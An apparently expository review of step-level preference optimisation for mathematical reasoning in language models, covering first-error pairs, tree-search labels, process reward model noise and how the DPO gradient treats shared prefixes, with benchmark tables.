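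The retest may be somewhat unfair to Step-DPO because the first two models in the table trained on a ready-made dataset. They presumably learned from steps that other models had written, which Lai and colleagues had found less effective than a model's own.

The comparison is probably even less fair to whole-response DPO. A fall from 88.3% to 27.3% on elementary problems looks like a failed training run and is unlikely to result from coarse labels alone. In *Beyond Step Pruning* (AAAI-26), Zhao, Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with whole-response DPO and found that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 52.5%. The large gaps in the table therefore overstate the benefit of step-level pairs.

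### The trouble with relying on a judge

Step-DPO's main weakness is that a person or model has to find the first mistake in every failed solution. If the judge marks a step before the mistake, training lowers the probability of a correct step, while marking a later one leaves the mistake in the prefix and trains the model to continue from it. Some mistakes are also corrected later in the same solution, which makes the first mistake a less useful target. *SPPD* (Yi, Li and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP, 2025) describes GPT-4's judgements as expensive and prone to bias.

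An automatic judge is cheaper but also makes mistakes. The usual kind is a process reward model, which scores each step of a response. Yi and colleagues applied one to about 546,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, counting a score above 0.5 as a pass. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 29.5% had at least one step that did not pass.

Lu and colleagues found far fewer real errors when they checked by hand, which suggests that many of these flags were false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different models, and Lu and colleagues had already removed solutions containing visible corrections or apologies.

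### Making mistakes on purpose

Lu and colleagues induce a mistake instead of searching for one. They take a solution with a correct final answer, choose a random intermediate step, and have the model continue from there at a raised temperature until it produces a wrong answer. The original ending is preferred and the faulty one is rejected. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. Raising it to a high value all at once could make the model produce garbled strings, which contain no reasoning errors to learn from.

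This method needs only a check on the final answer, but it locates the mistake less precisely, since the error may come several steps after the branch point. The loss covers everything after the branch point in both solutions, so the rejected text can still include some correct steps. The higher temperature may also cause mistakes that the model would rarely make in normal use.

Lu and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary whole-response pairs, which they included to teach the general form of a solution. This made the training set larger, so they also trained a DPO baseline on a similar number of ordinary pairs. Each cell again gives accuracy on MATH followed by GSM8K.

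| Starting model | Before | DPO, similar amount of data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned by Lu and colleagues | 43.2 / 76.8 | 45.7 / 79.0 | 47.7 / 80.1 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 29.0 / 81.4 | 29.3 / 81.7 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 78.1 | 41.1 / 78.3 | 43.3 / 80.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, tuned by Lu and colleagues | 55.8 / 86.4 | 57.5 / 88.2 | 58.1 / 88.5 |

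Step-Controlled DPO scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The smallest differences are weak evidence by themselves, since 0.3 points on GSM8K is about four of its 1,319 test problems, but their consistent direction is better evidence. The 20-billion-parameter model also scored higher on three sets of Chinese problems, by 0.5, 1.0 and 4.4 points.

Lu and colleagues shaded each token of two wrong solutions by its implicit reward to see how the models assigned credit. One solution turned "4 less than a dozen" into 4 × (12 − 4). The other, for a problem asking for the remainder when $8 \cdot 10^{18} + 1^{18}$ is divided by 9, added the remainders 8, 1 and 1 when it should have multiplied the first two. The shading highlighted both errors for the Step-Controlled DPO model but neither for the plain DPO model.

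Two examples are very little evidence, and these are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues say that darker tokens have a higher implicit reward, but the dark tokens are the mistakes, which should ideally have a lower one. At most, the examples suggest that the model treats the wrong tokens differently from those around them.

### Taking the correct step from a reference solution

Zhao and colleagues take correct steps from the worked solutions already in supervised fine-tuning datasets. Their premise is that a model's sampled solutions to a mathematics problem often open in nearly the same way. For example, three solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to a problem about the coefficient of $x^{504}$ all begin by proposing to expand $(2+x)^{505}$. They argue that pairs with such similar openings confuse DPO. Whether this is true depends on how DPO's gradient treats shared tokens. However, the openings in this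 example are similar mostly in meaning. The first two solutions begin with "We" and the third with "Expand", so they have almost no shared prefix in the strict sense.

They also complain that pairs made from a model's own samples favour easy problems. A problem can enter the Step-DPO dataset only if the model first fails and then succeeds from a correct prefix, so the dataset tends to leave out the hardest ones. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem in that dataset, and for 75.6% of the problems, at least half the solutions were correct.

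ISLA uses problems that the model failed in all eight attempts. It splits the reference solution into steps. At each position, the model receives the problem and the preceding reference steps, then writes the next step. ISLA treats the reference step as preferred and the model's step as rejected. Every position gives a pair, so nobody has to find the first mistake.

However, this method doesn't check that the rejected step is wrong. A model that never solves a problem may still write a good second step, and training would then make that step less likely because it is worded differently from the reference.

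ISLA reduces this problem by keeping only the most informative positions. It scores each reference step by multiplying two quantities. The first is how much the step raises the model's chance of reaching the right answer, calculated as the prefix value after the step minus the prefix value before it. The second is how improbable the step is under the model, measured by its average negative log-probability per token, with extreme values limited.

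The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last two columns give results using 12% of the preferred text, or 20% for the smallest model.

| Model size | Before | Whole-response DPO | All steps | Random steps | Selected steps (ISLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.2 | 33.0 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| 7B | 48.6 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 55.0 |

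This is a fairer test of step-level pairs than the retest by Xu and colleagues, because the whole-response baseline also uses reference solutions as its preferred responses and doesn't collapse. Training on all steps beats this baseline by about one point for the two larger models. The 5.4-point lead for the 1.5B model is harder to interpret, because its accuracy of 3.2% before training suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected format. Some of the gain may come from learning that format.

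The preferred steps here come from outside the model, which seems to conflict with Lai and colleagues' finding. Both results could be true, because Zhao and colleagues didn't compare these steps with self-written ones on the same problems. The model may have few correct steps of its own to learn from on a problem it always fails.

### Scoring steps instead of looking for the first error

Yi and colleagues replace the search for the first mistake with a comparison of scores. The model writes two candidate steps at each point in a tree, and a process reward model scores each from 0 to 1. The two steps become a training pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.5. In one example, which evaluates $64^2 - 36^2$, both candidates follow the same five correct steps. One candidate computes the sum and difference of 64 and 36 as 100 and 28, and scores 0.934. The other multiplies 100 by 28, gets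 1,400 instead of 2,800, and scores 0.258.

They also change the loss so that the size of the gap matters. If $m_\theta$ is the margin from the step-level loss, and $V_w$ and $V_l$ are the scores after the preferred and rejected steps, their loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big( m_\theta - \gamma\,(V_w - V_l) \big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the gap affects the loss, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary step-level DPO. In the example, the gap is 0.676. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss at the start of training is 1.09 instead of 0.69, and the weight on the update is 0.66 instead of 0.5. The model therefore has to separate this pair further than one with a smaller gap before the updates become small.

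The derivation uses the value $V^*$ of a partial solution under the best possible model $\pi^*$. The implicit reward of a step under $\pi^*$ equals its immediate reward plus the change in $V^*$ that it causes. Subtracting that change gives the immediate reward, which Yi and colleagues assume determines the preference. When two sibling steps are compared, the value before the step cancels because they share it, but the difference between their values after the step remains as an extra term. The assumption is questionable because a process reward model mainly rates how promising a solution is after a step. If preferences depend on immediate reward plus future value, the extra term disappears and ordinary step-level DPO is already correct.

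The extra term improved accuracy slightly in the experiments. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.2% after supervised fine-tuning and whole-response DPO. Adding ordinary step-level DPO brought this to 69.6%, a fixed margin to 70.1%, and the varying margin to 71.0%. The 1.4-point difference between ordinary step-level DPO and the varying margin is only seven problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same three methods scored 48.8%, 49.2% and 51.2%.

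With two other process reward models, the Qwen result stayed between 70.5% and 71.8%, so the method doesn't seem to need one particular scorer. Yi and colleagues caution that such scorers fail on some tasks, and that their own scorer stayed fixed while the language model changed, which could make its scores less reliable over time.

Full-Step-DPO trains its own scorer from final answers. Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions to each problem and label every step 1 if its solution reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. These labels are crude, since step A in the rectangle tree gets a 1 from response A1 and a 0 from A2. But a scorer trained on many such labels does best by predicting their average, here 0.5, which is the prefix value. Xu and colleagues found that running extra completions from each step took much more computation and changed later accuracy by only about one point.

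Their training pairs are full solutions that need not share a prefix. For each problem, they match four high-scoring correct solutions with four low-scoring incorrect ones. They then divide the credit by weighting the gradient of each step. For step $i$ with score $r_i$, the weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\pm\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pm\gamma r_j}}$$

with a plus sign in the preferred solution and a minus sign in the rejected one. Here $\gamma$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. High-scoring steps get the most reinforcement in a correct solution, and low-scoring steps get the most discouragement in a wrong one.

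With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the adjustment is small. Suppose a rejected solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42, so most of the penalty still falls on the two steps that look correct. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can have more than about 1.65 times the weight of another.

Full-Step-DPO still had the best result in every row of the first table, beating Step-DPO by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Weighting steps by score may not be the only cause. The weights in each solution add up to 1, whereas ordinary DPO gives every step a weight of 1, so Full-Step-DPO also makes much smaller updates for the same pair. That could help explain why it didn't collapse as the DPO baseline did. Xu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on one model and found that accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too low or too high, which is some evidence that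 the scores themselves help.

Other work locates faulty steps by testing their effect on the outcome. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version of Step-DPO in which a process reward model uses sampled completions to label each step as consistent or inconsistent with a correct answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a system for agents that intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then creates a validated correction.

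*GPO* (2025) analyses step-level DPO theoretically when the reference model writes both sibling steps and the one with the higher advantage wins. A step's advantage, $A$, is the change in expected final reward that it brings. With these pairs, step-level DPO has the same optimal solution as a form of reinforcement learning that trains the model to imitate its own sampled steps, each weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. A correct step can lose such a comparison if its sibling leaves the model more likely to succeed.

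Pairs built around the first error never compare two correct steps. *CPL* (2024), whose training method uses advantage estimates, acknowledges that these pairs may have more accurate labels but argues that they explore too few of the possible lines of reasoning.

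## How does a search tree turn final answers into preferences between steps?

Pairs built around a first mistake need a judge to find that mistake. Tree search instead completes a response from many different points, checks only the final answers, and uses the results to estimate how promising each step is. Any two steps that follow the same prefix and have different estimates can then form a pair, even if both are correct. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero used to choose moves. In text, a prefix corresponds to a board position and a step to a move.

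### How the search builds its tree

The search repeats four stages, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, set out for language models:

1. Selection: starting at the prompt, the search moves down the tree, choosing one step at each branch point, until it reaches a prefix that it hasn't yet extended.
2. Expansion: the model writes one or more candidate next steps from that prefix.
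3. Rollout: the model completes the response from a new step, and a checker scores the final answer.
4. Backup: the search updates the statistics of every step on the path back to the prompt.

For each step $s$ after a prefix $u$, the search stores a visit count $N(u,s)$ and a value $Q(u,s)$. In the simplest version, the value is the average reward of the rollouts that passed through the step. Selection has to balance steps that have done well against steps that have had few chances. The standard rule, called UCT, picks the step with the highest score:

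$$Q(u,s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(u,s)}}$$

$N(u)$ is the number of visits to the prefix, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search favours rarely visited steps.

In the rectangle problem, suppose $c = 2$ and the search has completed each first step once. A1 earned 1 and B1 earned 0, so A scores 2.67 and B scores 1.67. The search selects A again and produces A2, which fails. Backup lowers A's value from 1 to 0.5. A now scores 1.98 and B scores 2.10, so the search selects B and produces B2, which also fails. With $c = 1$, it would have selected A again instead of B.

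The search now has two sibling pairs. At the first step, A beats B because A's value is 0.5 and B's is 0. At the second step, the ending of A1 beats the ending of A2. The endings of B1 and B2 tie, so they don't form a pair. A1's success is the only positive reward in the tree, but backup also raises A's value, so this one reward produces both pairs. Step-level DPO on these pairs favours A over B and penalises only the part of A2 that went wrong.

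A prefix value averages over the model's own continuations. A value from the search can differ from it because the search returns more often to continuations that have done well. If the search visited A1's ending nine times and A2's once, the value of A would be 0.9, even if the model would write the two endings equally often. With more rounds, the search's value therefore comes to measure how good a step is when good steps follow it.

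### Preference pairs from search on Mistral-7B

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, gave the method its standard form for DPO. Their selection rule also uses the model's own probabilities. It picks the step with the highest

$$Q(u,s) + c\;\frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x,u)}{|s|^{\lambda}}\;\frac{\sqrt{N(u)}}{1 + N(u,s)}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of the step and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on long steps. The bonus for a rarely visited step is larger if the model considers the step likely, so the search wastes less effort on strange continuations.

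Each prefix $u$ gets a score $R(u) = O(u) + C(u)$, and the reward for a step is the change in $R$ when that step is added. The outcome term $O$ is 1 for a finished response with the correct answer, −1 for a finished response with a wrong one, and 0 for an unfinished response. The self-evaluation term $C$ is the probability the model gives to the option "correct" when asked whether the solution so far is heading in the right direction.

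Once a rollout reaches the end, backup applies two updates to each step on the path, from last to first. Writing $us$ for the prefix $u$ extended by the step $s$, they are

$$Q(u,s) \leftarrow R(us) - R(u) + \gamma\,V(us), \qquad V(u) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{s} N(u,s)\,Q(u,s)}{\sum_{s} N(u,s)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The value of a prefix is the average value of its next steps, weighted by visits.

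If $\gamma$ is 1 and every rollout below a step has finished, the intermediate scores cancel along each path, and $Q(u,s)$ equals the average score of the finished responses below the step, minus $R(u)$. Siblings share $R(u)$, so only their finished responses determine their order. The model's scores for unfinished steps matter more if $\gamma$ is below 1 or if no response below the step has finished. Steps with no finished response are probably common, because Xie and colleagues ran only five rounds of search per step, with up to five candidates for the first step.

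At every depth of a finished tree, the method pairs the sibling with the highest value and the sibling with the lowest. If several parents are available at a depth, it chooses the one with the largest product of its visit count and the range of its children's visit counts. In one tree for a science question, the two final steps had values of 0.71 and −0.45, although the model had given them almost the same probability, 0.380 and 0.388.

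Because such values are noisy, Xie and colleagues soften the labels. If $m_\theta$ is the margin, and $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visit counts of the preferred and rejected steps, the loss for one pair is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_\theta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m_\theta), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

This treats the label as having a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. If the preferred step has four visits and the rejected step has one, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Ordinary DPO has no such minimum, so it keeps pushing the two steps apart.

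Visit counts are an imperfect measure of confidence. In the rectangle search, A and B had two visits each, so $\alpha$ would be one half and training would leave their margin at zero. If the rejected step had more visits than the preferred one, the loss would favour the rejected step.

After each round of training, the updated model builds new trees. Xie and colleagues justify this with a theorem about an idealised version of DPO that reaches zero loss. The loss can reach zero when the model gives the dataset's rejected responses zero probability, even if the best response remains unlikely. If the data come from a fixed model that never writes some bad response, training never penalises that response, even if the model in training now writes it often. Sampling from the current model eventually produces the bad response, so training can penalise it.

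### What the step-level pairs added

The experiments started from Mistral-7B, which Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. The whole-response version used the same kinds of feedback and a similar amount of computation. Each cell shows accuracy in percent. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
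|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 |
| Step-level pairs, all from the initial model | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 |
| Whole-response DPO, new samples each round | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 |
| Step-level pairs, new samples each round | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 |
| The same, with ground-truth solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 | – |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on step-level pairs. Whole-response DPO gained 3.8 points on GSM8K, and step-level pairs added only one more point, or about 13 test problems. On MATH, whole-response DPO did better than step-level pairs by 0.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, step-level pairs led by 1.1 points, while sampling from the updated model instead of the initial one added 5.6.

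CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, is the main exception. Step-level training scored 74.8%, higher than whole-response DPO (63.1%) but lower than a model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned to answer without writing out any reasoning (79.3%). They suggest that the base model lacked some of the necessary knowledge, in which case a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to go wrong.

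Xie and colleagues attribute the close result on MATH partly to wrong labels. When they added ground-truth solutions to the search, the accuracy of the training labels rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 34.7%. This suggests that label quality matters, but better labels may not explain the whole gain. For tasks on which the initial model did poorly, they also trained on the ground-truth steps, so the model may have learned from the better text too.

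The self-evaluation also depends on an answer key, because its prompt includes an example answer. Xie and colleagues measured how well the scores separated correct from incorrect solutions using AUC, the chance that a correct solution scores above an incorrect one. Without the example answer, the AUC fell from 76.6% to 48.1% on MATH, which is no better than guessing, and from 74.7% to 62.0% on GSM8K.

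Before preference training, the model solved 75.9% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, while a search guided by the known answers found a correct solution to 85.8%. Training on step-level pairs raised the single-attempt figure to 80.7%, so the model gained about half of the search's benefit when answering directly. Leaving self-evaluation out of the search reduced its success rate by only 1.4 points, so most of the guidance came from the known answers.

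### Adding a value model

DPO uses the search values only to choose the pairs. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) also train the model to predict these values. They add a small output layer, the value head, which takes a partial solution and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Its first training target is the value from the search, or the final reward if the solution is complete.

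Chen and colleagues use rollouts that need less computation, because the model writes only one more step from a newly reached prefix. If that step ends the solution, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one; otherwise it is 0. Backup then updates a running average of these values. For each of 15,000 training questions, they built trees until they had four correct solutions or had built ten trees.

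The main training stage uses three losses together. If $\Delta V$ is the value head's score for the preferred step minus its score for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m_\theta) \;+\; \max(0,\ \gamma - \Delta V) \;+\; \big(m_\theta - \mathrm{sg}[\Delta V]\big)^2$$

The first term is step-level DPO. The second trains the value head to separate the two steps by at least $\gamma$, here a chosen constant. The third pulls the DPO margin towards the value head's estimate of the gap, and "sg" means this term doesn't change the value head. Since $\Delta V$ can't exceed 2, the third term also discourages the margin from growing without limit.

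The table gives results for DeepSeekMath-Base-7B when it answers without the value head. GaoKao2023 contains Chinese college entrance exam questions, and OCWCourses contains university science problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| Whole-response DPO | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| Step-level method without the third term | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
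| Full method | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |

The third row is the closest to plain step-level DPO, although it still trains the value head. It beats whole-response DPO by 0.8 to 3.8 points, and the third term adds another 0.9 to 2.1. These gains are more consistent than those of Xie and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in model, search and loss, so it's unclear which difference explains this.

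The value head can also guide the model while it answers. In step-level beam search, the model proposes several next steps, and the value head scores the partial solutions to determine which ones to keep. If the search keeps only one partial solution, every comparison is between siblings. If it keeps three, the value head must also compare steps that follow different prefixes. With the full method, keeping three instead of one raised accuracy on MATH from 64.4% to 67.2%. When Chen and colleagues left out the training on search values, so that the value head learned only from sibling pairs, keeping three instead of one lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 56.7%.

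This fits the earlier prediction that sibling comparisons can't determine how good their shared prefix is. The search values can be used to judge the prefix because they put every step in the tree on the same scale.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well the trained model's implicit reward ranked steps. It ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but did poorly on pairs from 200 test questions each from GSM8K and MATH. The value head was more stable on new questions, even when trained only on pairs. A model can therefore fit its step-level preferences without learning a general way to tell good steps from bad ones.

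### Search methods since 2025

Board game programs usually discard their rollouts after recording the result. A language model's rollout takes a lot of compute to produce and may be a useful solution, so Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *FastMCTS*, keep all its steps in the tree. Their search may also stop partway down a branch and sample another completion there, if completions from that step almost always succeed or almost always fail. The aim is to find varied solutions to easy problems and at least one solution to hard ones.

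On a set of English mathematics problems, this produced 5.9 correct solutions per problem, against 3.5 from independent sampling with slightly more tokens. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. Its average score was 52.7% after fine-tuning on correct solutions from independent sampling and 55.6% after fine-tuning on those from the trees. DPO on pairs from the trees raised the average to 56.6%. About three quarters of the total gain therefore came from having more correct solutions to imitate, and the rest from the preferences.

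*MCTS-EP* (2025) reports a similar pattern for agents that plan physical tasks. Removing fine-tuning on the successful attempts that the search found lowered the success rate from 87% to 53%. Removing DPO on the search's preference pairs left the success rate at 87% but raised the average number of steps from 9.9 to 11.8.

Other methods use the search to train a separate reward model. *MASPRM* (2025) does this for systems of cooperating agents, and forms pairs only from siblings so that each pair differs in a single action. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) trains reward models for mathematics on both search values and preferences derived from them. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) applies MCTS to questions about images and takes the preferred response from the search.

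Zhang, Zhou and colleagues identify a problem in how all these searches count visits. Each wording of a step is a separate child in the tree, with its own count. In the rectangle problem, if the model wrote step A as "The two sides add up to 10, so the missing one is 6," UCT would treat it as unexplored, however often the search had already tried the original wording. They prove that, in an idealised setting where every inferior option comes in $m$ equivalent versions, separate counts eventually multiply the reward lost to exploration by $m$.

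The solution estimates how familiar a step is from the model's internal representation of that step. Each time the search encounters a representation, it generates a new list of random values, each +1 or −1, and trains a small predictor to output that list from the representation. For a representation seen $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ lists, which has a mean square of about $1/n$, so the closer the predicted values are to zero, the more familiar the step. Similar representations tend to get similar predictions, so rewordings of a step partly share a count.

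Using these counts in both training and answering raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4 for Qwen3-4B over standard MCTS. The training used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but the counting problem also affects preference pairs. A search may choose two wordings of the same step as its best and worst siblings, and Xie and colleagues' label smoothing would then rely on counts that depend on how the search happened to divide its visits.

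### Sampling noise in the values

If completions from a prefix succeed with probability $p$, the average reward of $n$ independent rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With eight rollouts and $p = 0.5$, this is about 0.18. Halving it takes 32 rollouts.

Such errors often reverse the order of similar steps. Suppose two sibling steps have true success rates of 55% and 45%, and each gets eight rollouts. The better step gets more successes 56% of the time, the worse step gets more 26% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 18%. If the developer drops the ties, almost a third of the remaining labels are wrong. Each error does limited harm because the steps are nearly equal, and most labels are still right, but the errors add noise to every update.

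Choosing the highest and lowest of several siblings makes the problem worse. If five steps all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets eight rollouts, the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is about 0.4, so the developer would see what looks like a strong preference between equally good steps.

A search also distributes its rollouts unevenly. It soon stops visiting a step that starts badly, so the rejected step in a pair often has the less reliable estimate. A good step may fail in its first rollout or two and never get the further visits that would correct its low estimate. The simple formula for the standard error doesn't capture this, since it assumes a fixed number of independent rollouts.

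*COS(M+O)S* (2025), which searches over possible story plots, keeps a pair only if the values differ by a minimum amount and the preferred step's value is above 0.5. Requiring a minimum difference removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes small differences that are real. To get more information from the same computation, *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* uses twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method intended to give reliable step scores without many separate rollouts from each prefix.

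### Values depend on the model that completes the step

More rollouts can't fix every error in a step's estimated value, because the value also depends on the model that completes the solution. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak model may fail after a correct one. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in automatic step labels to these cases, since the labels measure what the completing model can do from a step rather than whether the step is correct.

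*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) tested the consequences for process reward models by training three of them on different labels. The first two learned from the same 860,000 responses. For one, each step was labelled with the Monte Carlo hard estimate from *Math-Shepherd*, which counts a step as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeds. For the other, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each step directly. The third model learned from about 264,000 human-labelled samples in PRM800K, a public dataset.

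They tested each reward model on two tasks. In Best-of-8, the model chose one of eight responses to each problem and was scored only on whether that response's final answer was correct. In ProcessBench, it had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or classify the solution as having none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
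|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The sources rank in opposite orders on the two tasks, though the differences in Best-of-8 are small. A majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Choosing such a response counts as a success in Best-of-8, so a reward model that correctly penalises the reasoning may score lower. When they checked responses with correct answers by hand, they found more of these cases on harder problems.

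In ProcessBench, the Monte Carlo model's results also depended on problem difficulty. On elementary GSM8K problems, it did best, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. On another olympiad set, it marked only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if the completing model often failed on hard problems after a correct step.

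The comparison between completions and the judge is better controlled than the comparison with human labels, because both methods were applied to the same responses. The human labels came from a different, smaller dataset, so differences in the text may explain part of their advantage. Those differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because the human-labelled data covered only MATH problems and still gave better results on the harder sets.

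Combining Monte Carlo labels with a judge's labels worked better than using Monte Carlo labels alone. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the responses for which the completions and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it performed about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, instead use a judge to detect when a completion later corrects the step being scored, and reduce that step's inflated reward. Together with a training method that gradually revises doubtful labels, this raised F1 by up to 27 points over training on the noisy labels.

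Researchers disagree about how to label a step when few of the rollouts from it succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried requiring more than one success in eight before counting a step as correct, and results got worse as they raised the threshold. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive labels on steps with very few successes act like wrong labels and harm training. Both could be right, since a low success rate may mean that the step is wrong and the model sometimes recovers, or that the step is correct and the problem is hard. Eight rollouts can also miss rare successes entirely, as a step with a true success rate of 10% will have none 43% of the time.

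These studies concern labels for single steps. Sibling pairs should be less sensitive to the model that completes the solutions, because both siblings start from the same prefix, and if the problem is too hard for the model, both values fall. But some weaknesses affect only one sibling. In the rectangle problem, a model that is poor at algebra might often fail after writing "Let the other side be $y$, so $8 + 2y = 20$" and succeed more often after step A. The search would then prefer A, although both steps are correct. If the same model is being trained, that preference may improve its answers in the short term, but it also makes the model less likely to practise the algebraic method.

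## What does DPO do to the tokens that both responses share?

Two siblings from a search tree may share hundreds of tokens before they differ. DPO doesn't directly make those tokens more or less likely, even when the training pair is two full responses, but some closely related losses do. DPO affects words that the two responses share after the branch point differently from those before it.

### Why the prefix cancels

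Take the pair A1 over A2 from the rectangle tree. Both responses contain step A. A1 continues with "Multiplying the sides gives 24" and A2 with "Adding the sides gives 10". Let $u$ be the shared prefix, $v_w$ the preferred continuation and $v_l$ the rejected one. Splitting the implicit reward of A1 at the branch point gives

$$\hat r_\theta(x, u v_w) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v_w \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_w \mid x, u)}$$

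The implicit reward of A2 has the same first term, followed by a term for $v_l$. Subtracting one from the other removes the first term, and the margin is

$$m_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v_w \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_w \mid x, u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v_l \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_l \mid x, u)}$$

This holds for every setting of the model's parameters, so the prefix also drops out of the gradient:

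$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_w \mid x, u) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_l \mid x, u)\big]$$

This is why whole-response DPO on this pair is the same as step-level DPO with full continuations.

The pair therefore neither penalises step A for A2's failure nor rewards it for A1's success.

The cancellation is exact only if the model computes the same prefix probabilities for both responses. Rounding and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can make them differ slightly. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks the shared prefix when applying DPO to tree data, so that those tokens add nothing to the gradient. Since the prefix already cancels in plain DPO, the mask can only remove the effect of these small differences.

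### What happens at the branch point

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on all the logits. At the branch point, both responses have the same context, so the normalising term is the same and cancels too. If $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the logits of "Multiplying" and "Adding", then

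$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{Multiplying} \mid x, u) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{Adding} \mid x, u) = z_w - z_l$$

The derivative of this difference is +1 for the preferred token's logit, −1 for the rejected token's logit and 0 for every other logit. DPO multiplies these values by $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which sets how strongly it pushes each logit up or down.

Suppose the preferred token, "Multiplying", has a probability of 0.5, the rejected token, "Adding", has 0.3, and all other tokens together have 0.2. Raising the preferred token's logit by 0.1 and lowering the rejected token's by 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.20. If the preferred token started at 0.3 and the rejected one at 0.5, they would end at about 0.34 and 0.46. The preferred token becomes more likely in both cases. For a small change $\delta$ in each logit, its log-probability rises by about $\delta(1 - p_w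 + p_l)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the starting probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens, and this amount can't be negative.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression. The expression assumes that training can move each logit independently, which isn't true of a real model.

### Identical words after the branch point

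The words "the sides gives" appear in both A1 and A2, but they follow "Multiplying" in one and "Adding" in the other. The model therefore makes a separate prediction for each occurrence, and the two predictions don't cancel.

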